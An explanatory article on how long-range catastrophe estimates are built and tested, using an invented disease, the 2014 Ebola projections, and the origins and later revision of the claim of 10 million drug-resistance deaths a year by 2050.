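# How long-range estimates of catastrophe are built and how reliable they prove

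## What a headline catastrophe estimate is and how it can be checked

A headline estimate is the single number that a long study of future harm becomes known for. It is rarely quoted with the assumptions behind it. One of the most quoted is 10 million deaths a year from drug-resistant infections by 2050. Epidemiologists, economists, engineers and, more recently, AI researchers produce such estimates, and governments use them to set priorities, often decades before the actual deaths can be counted.

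Seven cases follow: drug-resistant infections, the famine and collapse predicted in 1968 and 1972, British deaths from variant CJD (the human form of mad cow disease), deaths from tobacco, nuclear reactor accidents, the costs of climate change, and catastrophe caused by AI. They were chosen because they are well known and use a variety of methods, so the share that came true does not show how often such estimates succeed in general. Measuring that requires systematic studies of forecast accuracy.

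### The shared form

Nearly all these estimates have the same four parts:

1. a baseline, which is an estimate of present harm
2. a rule for how that harm changes over time
3. a counterfactual, the imagined alternative world against which the analyst counts deaths or costs
4. a conversion into deaths or money

An invented disease, reed fever, shows how the parts of an estimate fit together. Suppose a country has 10,000 cases a year (the baseline), and cases grow by 2.8% a year, which doubles them in 25 years (the rule). Ten in every hundred patients die, but two of those ten were so frail that they would have died that year anyway. For every hundred cases, the country therefore has eight more deaths than it would have without the fever (the counterfactual). In 25 years, the toll is 10,000 × 2 × 0.08, or 1,600 deaths a year. To express the toll in money, an analyst puts a price on each death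 and then usually applies a discount rate, which scales down future costs so that they can be compared with present ones.

The 1,600 are attributable deaths, meaning deaths that would not have occurred without the cause in question. Doctors could not identify them individually. *Methodological Framework for World Health Organization Estimates of the Global Burden*, a guide to counting deaths from contaminated food, gives the example of aflatoxin, a poison that raises the risk of liver cancer. Nobody can tell which liver cancers aflatoxin caused, so deaths are attributed to it statistically.

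The usual technique is comparative risk assessment, which *Burden of disease attributable to unsafe drinking water, sanitation, and hygiene* describes. The analyst needs the share of people exposed, the relative risk (how much more often exposed people fall ill or die) and a counterfactual level of exposure, often the lowest achievable. Say one adult in ten has had reed fever, and survivors die of kidney failure at twice the rate of other adults. With a share p exposed and a relative risk RR, the attributable fraction is p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1)), here 0.1/1.1, or one eleventh. If 11,000 people a year die of kidney failure, 1,000 of those deaths are attributable to the fever. The 1,600 figure excludes them, and a rival study that included them would report a much larger number from the same facts.

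Attributable deaths are also easy to mistake for deaths that a policy could prevent. *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment*, part of the Global Burden of Disease study for 2015, distinguishes attributable burden, the harm caused by past exposure, from avoidable burden, the future harm that a change in exposure would prevent. For example, ending reed fever tomorrow would not repair the kidneys of people who have already had it. Even a completely successful policy postpones deaths rather than abolishing them, as *The brave new world of lives sacrificed and saved* points out, which is a reason to measure years of life lost instead.

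### Scenarios and forecasts

"If growth continues at 2.8% and treatment does not improve, reed fever will kill 1,600 people a year" is a scenario. It describes what would follow if the stated assumptions held, not how likely they are. "There is a 90% chance that reed fever will kill between 500 and 5,000 people a year" is a forecast. Its range is an uncertainty interval, meant to contain the true value with the stated probability. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, distinguish forecasts of "what will happen" from scenarios of "what would happen if".

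Authors do not always keep to these labels. *Definitions and Role of Scenarios*, from the IPCC (the United Nations' climate science panel), says a projection becomes a forecast when someone calls it "most likely". But the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) noted that some studies use "scenario" for their best guess. Readers therefore have to check whether a study claims its estimate is likely, whatever label it uses.

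A sensitivity analysis recalculates the result with changed inputs to see which affect it most. Raising the death rate of reed fever from 8% to 9% increases the estimated toll from 1,600 to 1,800. Raising yearly growth from 2.8% to 5% instead increases the toll to 2,700, because growth compounds for 25 years. The growth rate is therefore the input most worth researching further.

The condition attached to a scenario is the first thing to get lost. In September 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. CDC's *Questions and Answers* included the condition "without additional interventions or changes in community behavior". The news agency story by Sheridan (2014) called this a worst-case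 scenario in its first sentence, but its headline, *US warns Ebola could infect 1.4 million by 2015*, gave the larger number without the condition.

### How errors multiply

The parts of an estimate are multiplied together, so their errors multiply too. Suppose the analyst knows each of the three reed-fever factors (cases, growth, death rate) to within a factor of 2, meaning a 90% chance that the truth lies between half and double the stated value. Suppose also that the errors are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve and an estimate of twice the true value is as likely as one of half the true value. Slob (1994) reports in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models* that multiplied factors with lognormal errors are ubiquitous in risk assessment and that the combined error can be worked out on a desk calculator.

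Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. When errors are independent, their variances add, so the width of the combined error grows with the square root of the number of factors. Each factor has a half-width of ln 2, about 0.69, so three of them have a combined half-width of √3 × 0.69, about 1.20. Converting back gives a ratio of e^1.20, about 3.3. Dividing and multiplying the toll of 1,600 by this ratio gives a 90% interval of roughly 480 to 5,300. *Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo* gives the general rule that the product of N such factors, each uncertain by a ratio r, is uncertain by a ratio of r^√N, which here is 2^√3.

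Multiplying all the low values together, and then all the high ones, gives a factor of 8 instead. That is too pessimistic if the errors are independent, because all three values are unlikely to be badly wrong in the same direction at once. Shared errors make this more likely. For example, if one hospital network in the worst-hit province supplied both the case count and the death rate, both are probably too high.

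| Relation between the three errors | Combined factor | 90% interval around 1,600 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.3 | 480 to 5,300 |
| Correlation of one half between each pair | 5.5 | 290 to 8,700 |
| Perfectly correlated | 8 | 200 to 12,800 |

Modellers have made this mistake in practice. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reviewed 66 studies and compared how precisely they estimated the number of people each patient infects. Models fitted to cumulative case counts had uncertainty intervals about 85% narrower than those of models fitted to separate counts for each period, typically a week. Each cumulative count includes all the earlier ones and their errors, so treating the counts as independent evidence makes the result look far more certain than it is.

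The inputs may be less certain than their authors think. *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a guide for aerospace engineers by Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, warns that experts asked for a 5th and a 95th percentile tend to give something closer to the 25th and 75th. If that happened with reed fever, each "factor of 2" is really a factor of about 5.4, and the product is uncertain by a factor of about 19. Lognormal errors also make the mean higher than the median. Even with the original factors of 2 and independent errors, the median toll is 1,600 and the mean about 2,100, and an author can defend either as the best estimate.

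### Four ways to judge an estimate

The most important test of a forecast is to compare it with the outcome, but one result is weak evidence. An event given a 10% chance may happen without the forecaster having been wrong, and a forecast may look accurate because two large errors cancelled. When a scenario misses, either its assumptions did not hold or the model was faulty. Howerton's team tried to separate these two causes for American projections of COVID-19, in which unforeseen variants made key assumptions wrong after 22 weeks on average. When the team looked only at weeks and scenarios whose assumptions had stayed close to reality, the 95% intervals of single models typically contained only about 40% of the case counts, and those of the combined models 79%. The intervals were therefore too narrow even when the assumptions held. Estimates of attributable deaths are harder to check because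 the outcome is itself an estimate, since nobody observes how many people would have died without the cause in question.

Long-range estimates also imply near-term figures that can be checked. Under constant percentage growth, reed fever should reach about 11,500 cases after five years, and a count of 15,000 would discredit the growth rule two decades early. A count of 11,500 would be weaker evidence in the rule's favor, because it also fits a fixed increase of 300 cases a year. After fifty years, the growth rule gives 40,000 cases and the fixed increase gives 25,000. Early agreement is weak evidence wherever the predicted disaster depends on growth accelerating later.

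A third check is to compare the number with a later estimate based on better data. This works best when each part of the estimate is compared separately. Imagine that a national blood survey finds 30,000 cases of reed fever a year where the first study had 10,000. If the first study counted deaths correctly, its death rate among cases was three times too high, but the toll of 1,600 stays the same. A later estimate that uses the same sources as the earlier one can repeat its flaws, and a new baseline does not test the rule of change. A later number can also be lower because circumstances have changed, even if the first estimate was sound. When CDC published new Ebola estimates in January 2015, its *Questions and Answers* (2015) explained that the first set had described an epidemic that nobody acted to slow, and that much had been done since.

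The last check is to audit the method: people who did not produce the estimate examine its data, calculations and claims. WHO's *Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting* list 18 items that authors should report, including input data and methods, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) requires its assessors to name each source of uncertainty and its effect on the conclusion. An audit can begin on the day of publication, which matters a great deal for catastrophes that have never happened. It can expose arithmetic mistakes, double counting, intervals that are too narrow and conditions that were in the analysis but left out of the press release. It cannot establish whether the number is right, because careful work on a false assumption gives a false result and a careless estimate may be correct by luck.

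### Warnings that change the outcome

Suppose the health ministry reads the reed-fever study, drains the reed beds, and 25 years later the disease kills 50 people a year. Against that outcome, the estimate looks absurd. In Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet’s Paradox* (2025), the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less credit the prophet gets afterwards. His example is a critic who cited the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer as a failed prediction, although the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that cut the chemicals responsible, helped prevent the disaster. The same mistake can also distort the next estimate, because anyone who treats the good result as evidence of how dangerous the threat would be without intervention will set the risk too low. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this problem in hospital models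 retrained on patients whom an earlier prediction had helped.

*Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the theoretical worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who held that any authoritative economic forecast changes the activity it describes and so invalidates itself. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, writing on prices, and Simon, writing on elections, replied that it is possible in principle to find a prediction that matches the outcome it causes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simple case where no such prediction exists. Officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak exceeds one half, and distancing always works. A forecast above one half then leads to few cases, and any other forecast leads to many, so no number is correct. Forecasters can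 solve the problem by making two conditional forecasts, one of many cases without distancing and one of few cases with it. Both are true, but only one can be checked, because officials either impose distancing or don't.

The claim that a warning averted a disaster therefore needs indirect evidence. The warning should have included the condition from the start. The action must have come before the decline and been large enough to explain it, and somebody should have measured its effect without relying on the model that produced the warning. The most useful evidence comes from places where action came late or never, because the original projection should have come true there.

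The gap was very large for Ebola. The epidemic ended with 28,610 reported cases and 11,308 deaths, according to Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2017) in *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*. In *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, CDC modellers Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues credit the response for the difference. They recall that they had also projected a steep decline if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or equivalent care and burials were safe. They also note that ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion in aid by March 2015.

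An intermediate check gives them partial support. The model had implied about 23,000 reported cases in Liberia by 31 October 2014, and the country reported 6,525. Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, calculated that isolating patients from 23 September onwards had prevented 9,097 cases, a little over half of the gap. Because they used the same model and adjusted the share of patients in each kind of care until the output matched the reported cases, their result is more a consistency check than a test.

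Chowell's team found evidence that the projection was too steep from the start. District figures, which became public only in November 2014, showed local outbreaks growing more slowly than exponentially. In Guéckédou, the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, the slower growth was visible by April, before any large-scale intervention. People had changed their behaviour on their own, and the virus mostly spread within families and among close contacts. Other groups made the same error. Chretien and colleagues found that, of 22 models that assumed no further response, 18 predicted too many cases.

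The timing of local declines further complicates CDC's account. In Lofa County, Liberia, cases were already falling at the end of August, weeks before the September warning. *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes* credits much of that fall to a treatment centre that had expanded to 100 beds, so isolation worked there before the warning could have contributed. *Decreased Ebola Transmission after Rapid Response to Outbreaks in Remote Areas, Liberia* reports that transmission fell by 94% in nine remote outbreaks after response teams began work. But that is a before-and-after comparison, and some of the fall would probably have happened anyway if local outbreaks tend to end on their own after a few rounds of infection.

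The response probably prevented many thousands of cases, and the estimate of 550,000 was probably too high even for an epidemic without intervention. Chowell and colleagues criticized the exponential models but thought the dire early numbers had probably prompted the international response.

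## How the figure of 10 million deaths a year from drug resistance was made

In July 2014 the British prime minister, David Cameron, set up a Review on Antimicrobial Resistance under Jim O'Neill, a former Goldman Sachs economist. Antimicrobial resistance is the ability of bacteria, viruses and parasites to survive the drugs meant to kill them. In its first paper, in December 2014, the Review estimated that resistance was causing about 700,000 deaths a year and would cause 10 million a year by 2050, with an economic loss over those decades of up to $100 trillion.

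The Review had commissioned two models, one from the consultancy KPMG and one from RAND Europe, a research institute. The figure of 10 million appears in neither study. The O'Neill Institute, a health-law centre at Georgetown University unrelated to the Review's chairman, pointed this out in 2020 and added that the Review never said exactly where the number came from. To trace it, one has to check which of the two models' results come close.

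### KPMG's chain

KPMG's *The global economic impact of anti-microbial resistance* (2014) covers 156 countries, three bacteria (*E. coli*, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and *Staphylococcus aureus*) and three diseases (malaria, HIV and tuberculosis). KPMG chose these six because data on them existed. For each, it multiplied the number of infections by the share that resist treatment and by the attributable mortality, which is the share of patients with a resistant infection who die but would have survived a treatable one.

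The infection counts for the bacteria came from a European database of bloodstream infections reported by hospital laboratories. KPMG scaled these counts up to whole countries, using the population that the reporting hospitals served. It had no counts for countries outside the EU, Norway and Iceland, so it applied the average EU infection rate to their populations, which meant assuming that *E. coli* infections were as common in Nigeria and Bangladesh as in the EU. Resistance rates for the rest of the world came from a World Health Organization survey, and where a country had no rate, KPMG used the average for its region.

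KPMG used multipliers to estimate the number of resistant infections outside the bloodstream. For every 100 resistant *E. coli* infections in the blood, it added 119 in the lungs and airways, 33 in skin and soft tissue and 119 in the urinary tract. It put attributable mortality at 30% for bloodstream infections, 21% for lung and airway infections, 4% for skin and soft tissue infections and 1% for urinary tract infections. Including the added infections nearly doubles the estimated deaths from *E. coli* and multiplies those from *S. aureus* by 2.7.

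KPMG handled malaria, HIV and tuberculosis separately, with infection numbers from the Global Burden of Disease study. Attributable mortality for tuberculosis ranged from 15.9% in the Americas to 28.3% in Africa. For HIV and malaria, KPMG consulted experts and settled on 15% and 1.5%. The experts also expected resistance to increase the number of malaria cases, so in every scenario KPMG raised each country with less malaria than its region's average to that average. One of the regions stretched from India to Japan and Australia. As a result, KPMG's worst scenario has about 1.1 million people in Japan and 270,000 in Australia dying of drug-resistant malaria by 2050, although malaria is endemic in neither country. These deaths are a small part of the total, but anyone checking the results country by country would have noticed them.

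### Four scenarios

The steps so far describe the present. To estimate deaths in 2050, KPMG kept infection rates the same or doubled them, and raised resistance by 40 percentage points or to 100%. For example, if a region has 1,000 *E. coli* bloodstream infections, 15% of them resistant, and attributable mortality is 30%, the calculation before these changes gives 1,000 × 0.15 × 0.30 = 45 deaths.

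| Scenario | Infections | Resistance | Deaths in the example | KPMG's loss of world GDP in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rates | 1,000 | 15% | 45 | – |
| A | 1,000 | 55% | 165 | 1.66% |
| B | 1,000 | 100% | 300 | 3.40% |
| C | 2,000 | 55% | 330 | 3.44% |
| D | 2,000 | 100% | 600 | 6.08% |

In scenario C, deaths rise more than sevenfold, from 45 to 330, and the whole increase comes from the two assumptions. KPMG assumed that resistance would jump at once to the new level and stay there until 2050, with no new drugs, rather than fitting a trend to past data. Scenario C multiplies deaths by 18 where only 5% of infections are already resistant, but by 3.3 where 60% are.

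KPMG's summary describes scenario A as "an absolute increase in current rates of resistance by 40%", but elsewhere KPMG omits the word "absolute". A reader could then take 40% as a relative rise, from 15% to 21%, which with doubled infections gives 126 deaths instead of 330. The O'Neill Institute seems to have read the 40% as the new level of resistance, which gives 240 deaths.

KPMG's country table shows that it must have added 40 percentage points to resistance rates rather than raised them by 40%, so 330 is the right answer. The table has 15.6 million malaria deaths in India under scenario A and 38.4 million under B. KPMG's data showed resistance to the main malaria drug only in parts of South East Asia and Africa, so India presumably started at zero, and a 40% relative rise would have left it there. In Thailand the two scenarios give almost the same toll, which makes sense if resistance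 there was already above 60%, because adding 40 points would then take it to 100% under A as well.

### Where the 10 million probably came from

The 10 million figure most likely came from scenario C. De Kraker, Stewardson and Harbarth, whose critique comes below, and the O'Neill Institute both thought so. A rough calculation supports this. KPMG gave no yearly death toll for the world, but under scenario D it expected just under 700 million fewer people in 2050, or about 19 million a year over 36 years. The GDP loss in scenario C is 57% of the loss in scenario D. If deaths are in the same proportion, there would be about 11 million a year in scenario C.

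Smith and Lichten (2016), of RAND, gave a different account in *Europe's fight against antimicrobial resistance*. They tied the 10 million deaths to "a world with no effective antibiotics", the most extreme case in RAND's model and a much stronger assumption than KPMG's 40 points.

RAND studied the same six infections, but its model is mainly economic. It uses equations to describe how businesses and consumers in five world regions interact. Resistance affects the model only by reducing the supply of labour, permanently through deaths and temporarily through illness. RAND's *Estimating the Economic Costs of Antimicrobial Resistance* gives results for seven scenarios, in which the world has between 11 million and 444 million fewer people by 2050 than it would have without resistance. The low figure assumes that countries keep resistance rates low, and the high figure assumes that no drug works.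 If resistance stays at current rates, the loss is 15 million. RAND describes these as losses of "world population" in the text, but its chart counts only people of working age.

These figures are population shortfalls, not deaths per year. But in RAND's worst case, the shortfall grows from 200 million in 2030 to 444 million in 2050, or by about 12 million a year. Both models can therefore produce a figure near 10 million a year from very different assumptions, and the published documents do not show which one the Review used.

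The two models also use different counterfactuals. RAND compared its scenarios with a world that has no resistance, so 10 million would be the total number of deaths from resistance. KPMG compared its scenarios with a world in which current resistance rates continue, so the 10 million would be in addition to the deaths that already occur.

### How lost workers become $100 trillion

KPMG calculated each country's output from its capital, labour force and productivity. It assumed a fixed ratio of capital to output, so losing 1% of workers reduces output by 1%. It also lowered productivity somewhat, reasoning that a population with a shorter life expectancy is less healthy at work. Under scenario C, world GDP in 2050 is 3.44% lower, a loss of about $8 trillion in that year on KPMG's projections.

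The $100 trillion is the sum of such losses over the years to 2050. If world output grows by 2.5% a year and the percentage loss rises steadily from zero to 3.44%, the losses add up to roughly $110 trillion. PBS's *New Report Details the Economic Costs of Superbug Threat* gave the Review's range as $60 trillion to $100 trillion. RAND's scenarios ranged from $2.1 trillion to $124.5 trillion.

Most of this sum also depends on the assumption that resistance gets much worse. RAND's *The Global Economic Costs of Antimicrobial Resistance* (2016) estimates a cumulative loss of almost $6 trillion over four decades if infection and resistance rates stay as they are. That is about a seventeenth of the headline figure.

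### The 700,000 baseline

The number usually quoted beside the 10 million has a different origin. The Center for Global Development's *Drug-Resistant Infections Are One of the World's Biggest Killers* (2022) explains how one of its authors calculated it for the Review. The Review took official death counts for the United States and Europe, assumed that the rest of the world had the American death rate, and added tuberculosis separately because it is so rare in America.

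The method can be roughly reproduced. The American count was 23,000 deaths a year, or about 7 per 100,000 people. At that rate, a world of a little over 7 billion people would have roughly 520,000 deaths a year. Adding a later UN estimate of 230,000 deaths from resistant tuberculosis brings the total to 750,000. The post calls the figure "flawed" and says it was meant to be low, because America has less resistance and better hospitals than most countries.

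The baseline of 700,000 deaths extrapolates American death rates, while the projection of 10 million multiplies European infection rates by assumed resistance. The fourteenfold difference between them therefore reflects both predicted growth and the difference in method. Some later papers misstate where the 700,000 came from. *Resistance proportions for eight priority antibiotic-bacterium combinations*, a 2019 modelling paper, describes it as deaths from the six infections in KPMG's model, and *Antimicrobial Resistance and Its Drivers* (2022) credits it to the WHO and the United Nations.

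### The 2016 critique

Two years after the Review's first paper, the infection specialists de Kraker, Stewardson and Harbarth went through KPMG's calculation step by step in *Will 10 Million People Die a Year due to Antimicrobial Resistance* (2016).

Large specialist hospitals are much more likely than small ones to report infections to the European database, and they treat sicker patients. KPMG applied the reporting hospitals' infection rates to whole countries, and then to the world, which probably made the rates too high for Europe. KPMG had mentioned a bias in the other direction, which arises when the areas that hospitals serve overlap. The same residents are then counted twice, so the infection rate comes out too low.

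Measured resistance rates depend on which patients doctors test. If 100 patients have bloodstream infections and ten of the infections are resistant, doctors who take blood cultures from everyone will find 10% resistance. If they test only the 30 patients who are sickest or whose first treatment failed, and all ten resistant cases are among them, they will find 33%. Selective testing is common in poor countries, so multiplying all infections by the measured percentage often overstates the number of resistant infections there.

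The multipliers for infections in other parts of the body have the weakest support. KPMG took them from a 2009 report by two European agencies, which had taken them from two hospital studies with data from 1999 and 2002. The Brooklyn study included 12 relevant bloodstream infections with resistant *Klebsiella*, and the Spanish study included four with resistant *S. aureus*. KPMG's multipliers for *S. aureus* (1.25, 5.25 and 0.75) would result from dividing 5, 21 and 3 infections elsewhere in the body by those four bloodstream infections. One more bloodstream infection in the Spanish hospital would have lowered the 5.25 multiplier to 4.2 and reduced the estimated number of resistant skin infections in every country.

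The attributable mortality figures, which ranged from 0.2% to 30%, came from the same European report, which did not explain how it had arrived at them. Most of the underlying studies gave either the raw share of patients who died or an odds ratio, which compares the odds of death in two groups. Neither converts easily into the share of deaths that resistance caused. Patients with resistant infections also differ from other patients. Petra Gastmeier, a hospital hygienist in Berlin, told Boytchev and Parsons (*Super bugs*, 2016) that patients with resistant *S. aureus* are older on average and so more likely to die anyway.

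KPMG's check on these values was faulty. It asked a specialist in Beijing, who had no figures for attributable mortality but put overall mortality among such patients at 20–30%, and sometimes above 50%. KPMG took this as support for its numbers, but overall mortality includes patients who would have died even if their infection had been treatable, so attributable mortality must be lower.

De Kraker's team found no empirical data to support any of the four scenarios. All four assume that the risk of death per infection stays constant until 2050, although deaths from sepsis had been falling as hospital care improved. Scenario C also assumes that new HIV and tuberculosis infections double, but the O'Neill Institute later pointed out that they were declining.

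The critics also objected that the Review's chapter with the 10 million figure gave exact numbers with no uncertainty interval, no sensitivity analysis and no clear reference to a scenario. KPMG had warned that its margins of error were "inevitably large" but had not estimated them. Because errors compounded at every step, a realistic interval would have been very wide.

As far as de Kraker and colleagues could tell, independent experts had not reviewed the results before publication either. KPMG had consulted specialists on its inputs and scenarios, but that is not a review of the results. The criticism applies more to KPMG than to RAND, because a university repository lists the full RAND report, by Taylor, Hafner and colleagues, as peer-reviewed. Richard Smith, one of the RAND report's authors, had attended the workshop where KPMG developed its scenarios, so the two studies were not fully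 independent.

The critique makes a strong case that the number was unreliable but does not establish that it was too high, because some of the faults inflate the toll and others reduce it. For example, applying Europe's infection rates to countries with poor sanitation may well undercount infections there. De Kraker and Gastmeier both declined to give Boytchev and Parsons their own estimate because the data were too poor.

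### The Review's defence and the number's effect

The Review called its figures "broad brush estimates" and expected academics to produce better ones. The models behind them covered only six infections and ignored most of the cost of treatment and any disruption to trade and travel. KPMG described a future in which patients refuse operations because an untreatable infection would be worse than the condition they already have, but it did not include the resulting harm in its estimate. Both KPMG and RAND concluded that they had probably underestimated the total.

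That argument is only partly convincing. A model that leaves out real harms can still overestimate the ones it includes, and the omissions are no reason to expect infections to double.

O'Neill defended the number mainly by saying that it had prompted action. He told Boytchev and Parsons that it had "helped spur huge momentum", and agreed that better data were needed. In a 2019 paper for the think tank Chatham House, he listed what had followed the Review: the Fleming Fund, through which Britain pays for disease surveillance abroad; a £50 million research fund with China; a place on the G20's agenda from 2015; and a UN political declaration in September 2016. He wrote that these things might have happened without the Review, "but I suspect not".

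This is the chairman's view of his own work, and it covers the whole Review, including its recommendations and two years of lobbying, so it is weak evidence of what the 10 million figure achieved alone. He also saw virtually no progress on diagnostics, vaccines or the market for new drugs. Sources with less stake in the Review agree that the number mattered. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (2024), which forecasts 1.91 million deaths in 2050, acknowledges the criticism of the Review's figure but credits it with helping to make resistance a leading health concern.

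The anthropologist Chandler (2019) argues in *Current accounts of antimicrobial resistance* that it took a projection to give the issue a place in world politics, because existing counts of deaths from resistance were patchy and fairly small beside those for other diseases. Many people in the field, she writes, openly regard the figures as having "more political than scientific value". She also noticed scientists and officials in several countries tracing the same steep upward curve in the air with one hand when they described the threat, but she could not find the curve in the scientific literature. KPMG's model does not contain it either, since resistance there rises in a single step and then stays flat.

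### From "could" to "will"

An accurate summary of the estimate is that deaths could reach about 10 million a year if infections doubled, resistance rose by 40 points and no new drugs appeared. The Review itself had already dropped most of these conditions. Its first paper stated that "a continued rise in resistance" would lead to 10 million deaths a year, wording that suggests the continuation of a trend. By February 2015, when it announced its second paper, the Review on Antimicrobial Resistance (2015) had turned both headline numbers into minimums of "at least" 10 million lives a year and "at least" $100 trillion.

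Other writers went further. Within days of the first paper, PBS reported that 10 million people "will die every year by 2050" unless governments acted. *The UK Commissioned Review on AMR has published its first paper* (2014), from the intergovernmental research body JPIAMR, made the same change but kept the words "up to". Five years later, Bill Bryson's bestseller *The Body* said resistance would lead to ten million deaths a year "at the current rate of spread". Neither model supports that claim. At current rates, RAND found a total loss of 15 million people by 2050.

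The comparison with cancer was also flawed. The Review's chart set resistance deaths in 2050 beside the 8.2 million people who were dying of cancer each year at the time, so it compared a future toll with a present one. Medical Xpress (2014) then wrongly reported the 8.2 million as the Review's estimate for cancer in 2050.

Some people kept the condition when they repeated the figure. In April 2019 a UN group wrote that deaths could reach 10 million "under the most alarming scenario if no action is taken". When the *New York Times* cited the UN that December, it kept the "could" but left out the scenario. O'Neill's retrospective, also from 2019, presents the two big numbers as what resistance "will cause".

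The cost estimate changed even more. Manufacturing Chemist's *Call to action to tackle antimicrobial resistance* (2016) turned the cumulative $100 trillion into $100 trillion a year, more than the world economy produced at the time. *Synergistic potential of probiotics and bacteriophages in combating multidrug-resistant microbial infections* (2026) still gives 10 million deaths a year as the projection for 2050, but it attributes the $100 trillion to the World Bank and moves its date from 2050 to 2030.

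## How the drug-resistance estimate has been revised since 2016

Figures from the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance (GRAM) project, an international collaboration that builds on the Global Burden of Disease study, eventually replaced the Review's. GRAM's first worldwide count, *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019* (2022), estimated that resistance caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019. Two years later, GRAM forecast 1.91 million deaths for 2050. Its estimate of present deaths was about 80% higher than the Review's 700,000, while its forecast for 2050 was about 80% lower than the Review's 10 million. The Review's figures implied a fourteenfold increase, whereas GRAM expects deaths to rise by about 70% between 2022 and 2050.

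### Counting from deaths instead of infections

KPMG started from infections and multiplied up to deaths. GRAM starts from the number of people who die of each cause and works out how many of those deaths involved resistance. This puts a ceiling on the result, because resistant infections cannot kill more people than infections do. The calculation has five steps:

1. Estimate how many deaths involved infection. This includes deaths recorded under another cause, such as a cancer patient who dies of a bloodstream infection during chemotherapy.
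2. Divide those deaths by type of infection, such as pneumonia or bloodstream infection.
3. Divide each type by the bacterium responsible.
4. Estimate what share of each bacterium's infections resist each drug.
5. Estimate how much more often resistant infections kill than treatable ones.

For 2019, the researchers gathered 471 million records, including death certificates, hospital discharges and laboratory tests. Their estimates covered 23 bacteria and 88 combinations of bacterium and drug in 204 countries and territories. Where a country had no data, they used statistical models to predict its values from other countries' data and from indicators such as antibiotic use.

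GRAM reports two totals, associated deaths and attributable deaths, which use different counterfactuals. Suppose 600 people in a country die of *E. coli* bloodstream infections, half of all such infections are resistant, and resistant infections kill 1.5 times as often as treatable ones. Then 360 of them had a resistant infection. These are associated deaths, which would not have happened if the patients had had no infection. If the same patients had caught a treatable infection instead, 240 would still have died, so the other 120 are attributable deaths.

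The researchers give both totals because nobody knows whether resistant infections replace treatable ones or add to them. The totals are also useful for different policies. Attributable deaths show the potential benefit of a new drug, which makes an infection treatable, while associated deaths are a better guide for a vaccine, which prevents the infection.

For 2019, GRAM estimated 1.27 million attributable deaths (95% interval 0.91 to 1.71 million) and 4.95 million associated deaths (3.62 to 6.57 million), which include the attributable ones. The ratio implies that a resistant infection is on average about a third more likely to kill than a treatable one.

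### How the forecast for 2050 works

*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* calls its main projection a "reference scenario" but defines it as a probabilistic forecast of the most likely future. The researchers started with an existing forecast of deaths from every cause, by age, sex and place. They then predicted what fraction of deaths in each of 19 groups of causes would be attributable to resistance. For this, they extended past trends with 12 statistical models and averaged the results, using weights from tests on data withheld from the models. Multiplying the deaths by these fractions gives 1.91 million attributable deaths in 2050 (1.56 to 2.26 million) and 39.1 million from 2025 to 2050, or about 1.5 million a year.

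The researchers estimated associated deaths in 2050 by multiplying their forecast of attributable deaths by the ratio of associated to attributable deaths in 2021, which gives 8.22 million (6.85 to 9.65 million). The result therefore adds no information about how resistance will develop beyond what is in the forecast of attributable deaths.

Most of the predicted increase comes from a larger and older population. The death rate from resistance rises from 14.2 to 20.4 per 100,000 people between 2022 and 2050, but it would fall to 12.4 if the mix of ages stayed constant. Deaths among children under five halve, while deaths among people aged 70 and over more than double. As a result, healthy years lost to resistance grow by only 9%.

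Past changes followed a similar pattern. Between 1990 and 2019, population growth and ageing added about 2.5 million associated deaths a year, and a rise in the share of infections that were resistant added 675,000. Lower death rates from sepsis, the organ failure that a severe infection can trigger, reduced the total by 3.1 million. With some smaller changes included, the net increase was only 163,000. KPMG's scenarios did not include a comparable improvement in prevention and care.

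GRAM also modelled two more optimistic scenarios. In the first, a regular supply of new drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, a group that includes *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, would prevent 11.1 million deaths from resistance by 2050. In the second, better care and wider access to antibiotics would prevent 92.0 million deaths, but this figure is not directly comparable with the first because it includes deaths unrelated to resistance. The paper mistakenly describes the 28 million deaths that would remain with new drugs as "annual", although they are the total for the whole period (39.1 million minus 11.1 million).

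### Comparing the forecast with 10 million

| | The Review | GRAM, attributable | GRAM, associated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in 2050 | 10 million | 1.91 million | 8.22 million |
| Future described | Severe scenario | Most likely course | Most likely course |
| Infections | Three bacteria, tuberculosis, malaria and HIV | 22 bacteria, including tuberculosis | 22 bacteria, including tuberculosis |
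| People counted | Those who would have survived a treatable infection | Those who would have survived a treatable infection | Everyone who dies with a resistant infection |

The Review's estimate of 10 million deaths should be compared with 1.91 million, because both count people whom a working drug would have saved. The 8.22 million figure also includes about 6.3 million people who would die even if their infections were treatable, so using it for the comparison wrongly makes the Review look nearly right.

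GRAM's paper encourages the mistake. It states that a direct comparison is impossible because the studies cover different infections and drugs, but then describes the Review's figure as "somewhat larger than our estimate of nearly eight million associated deaths". That passage omits GRAM's estimate of 1.91 million attributable deaths.

Even the better comparison is imperfect. GRAM excludes malaria and HIV, which would make its total smaller than the Review's, but it includes many bacteria that KPMG left out. If the 10 million came from KPMG's model, that figure also omits deaths that would occur at current resistance rates, so the real gap is wider than the difference between the two totals.

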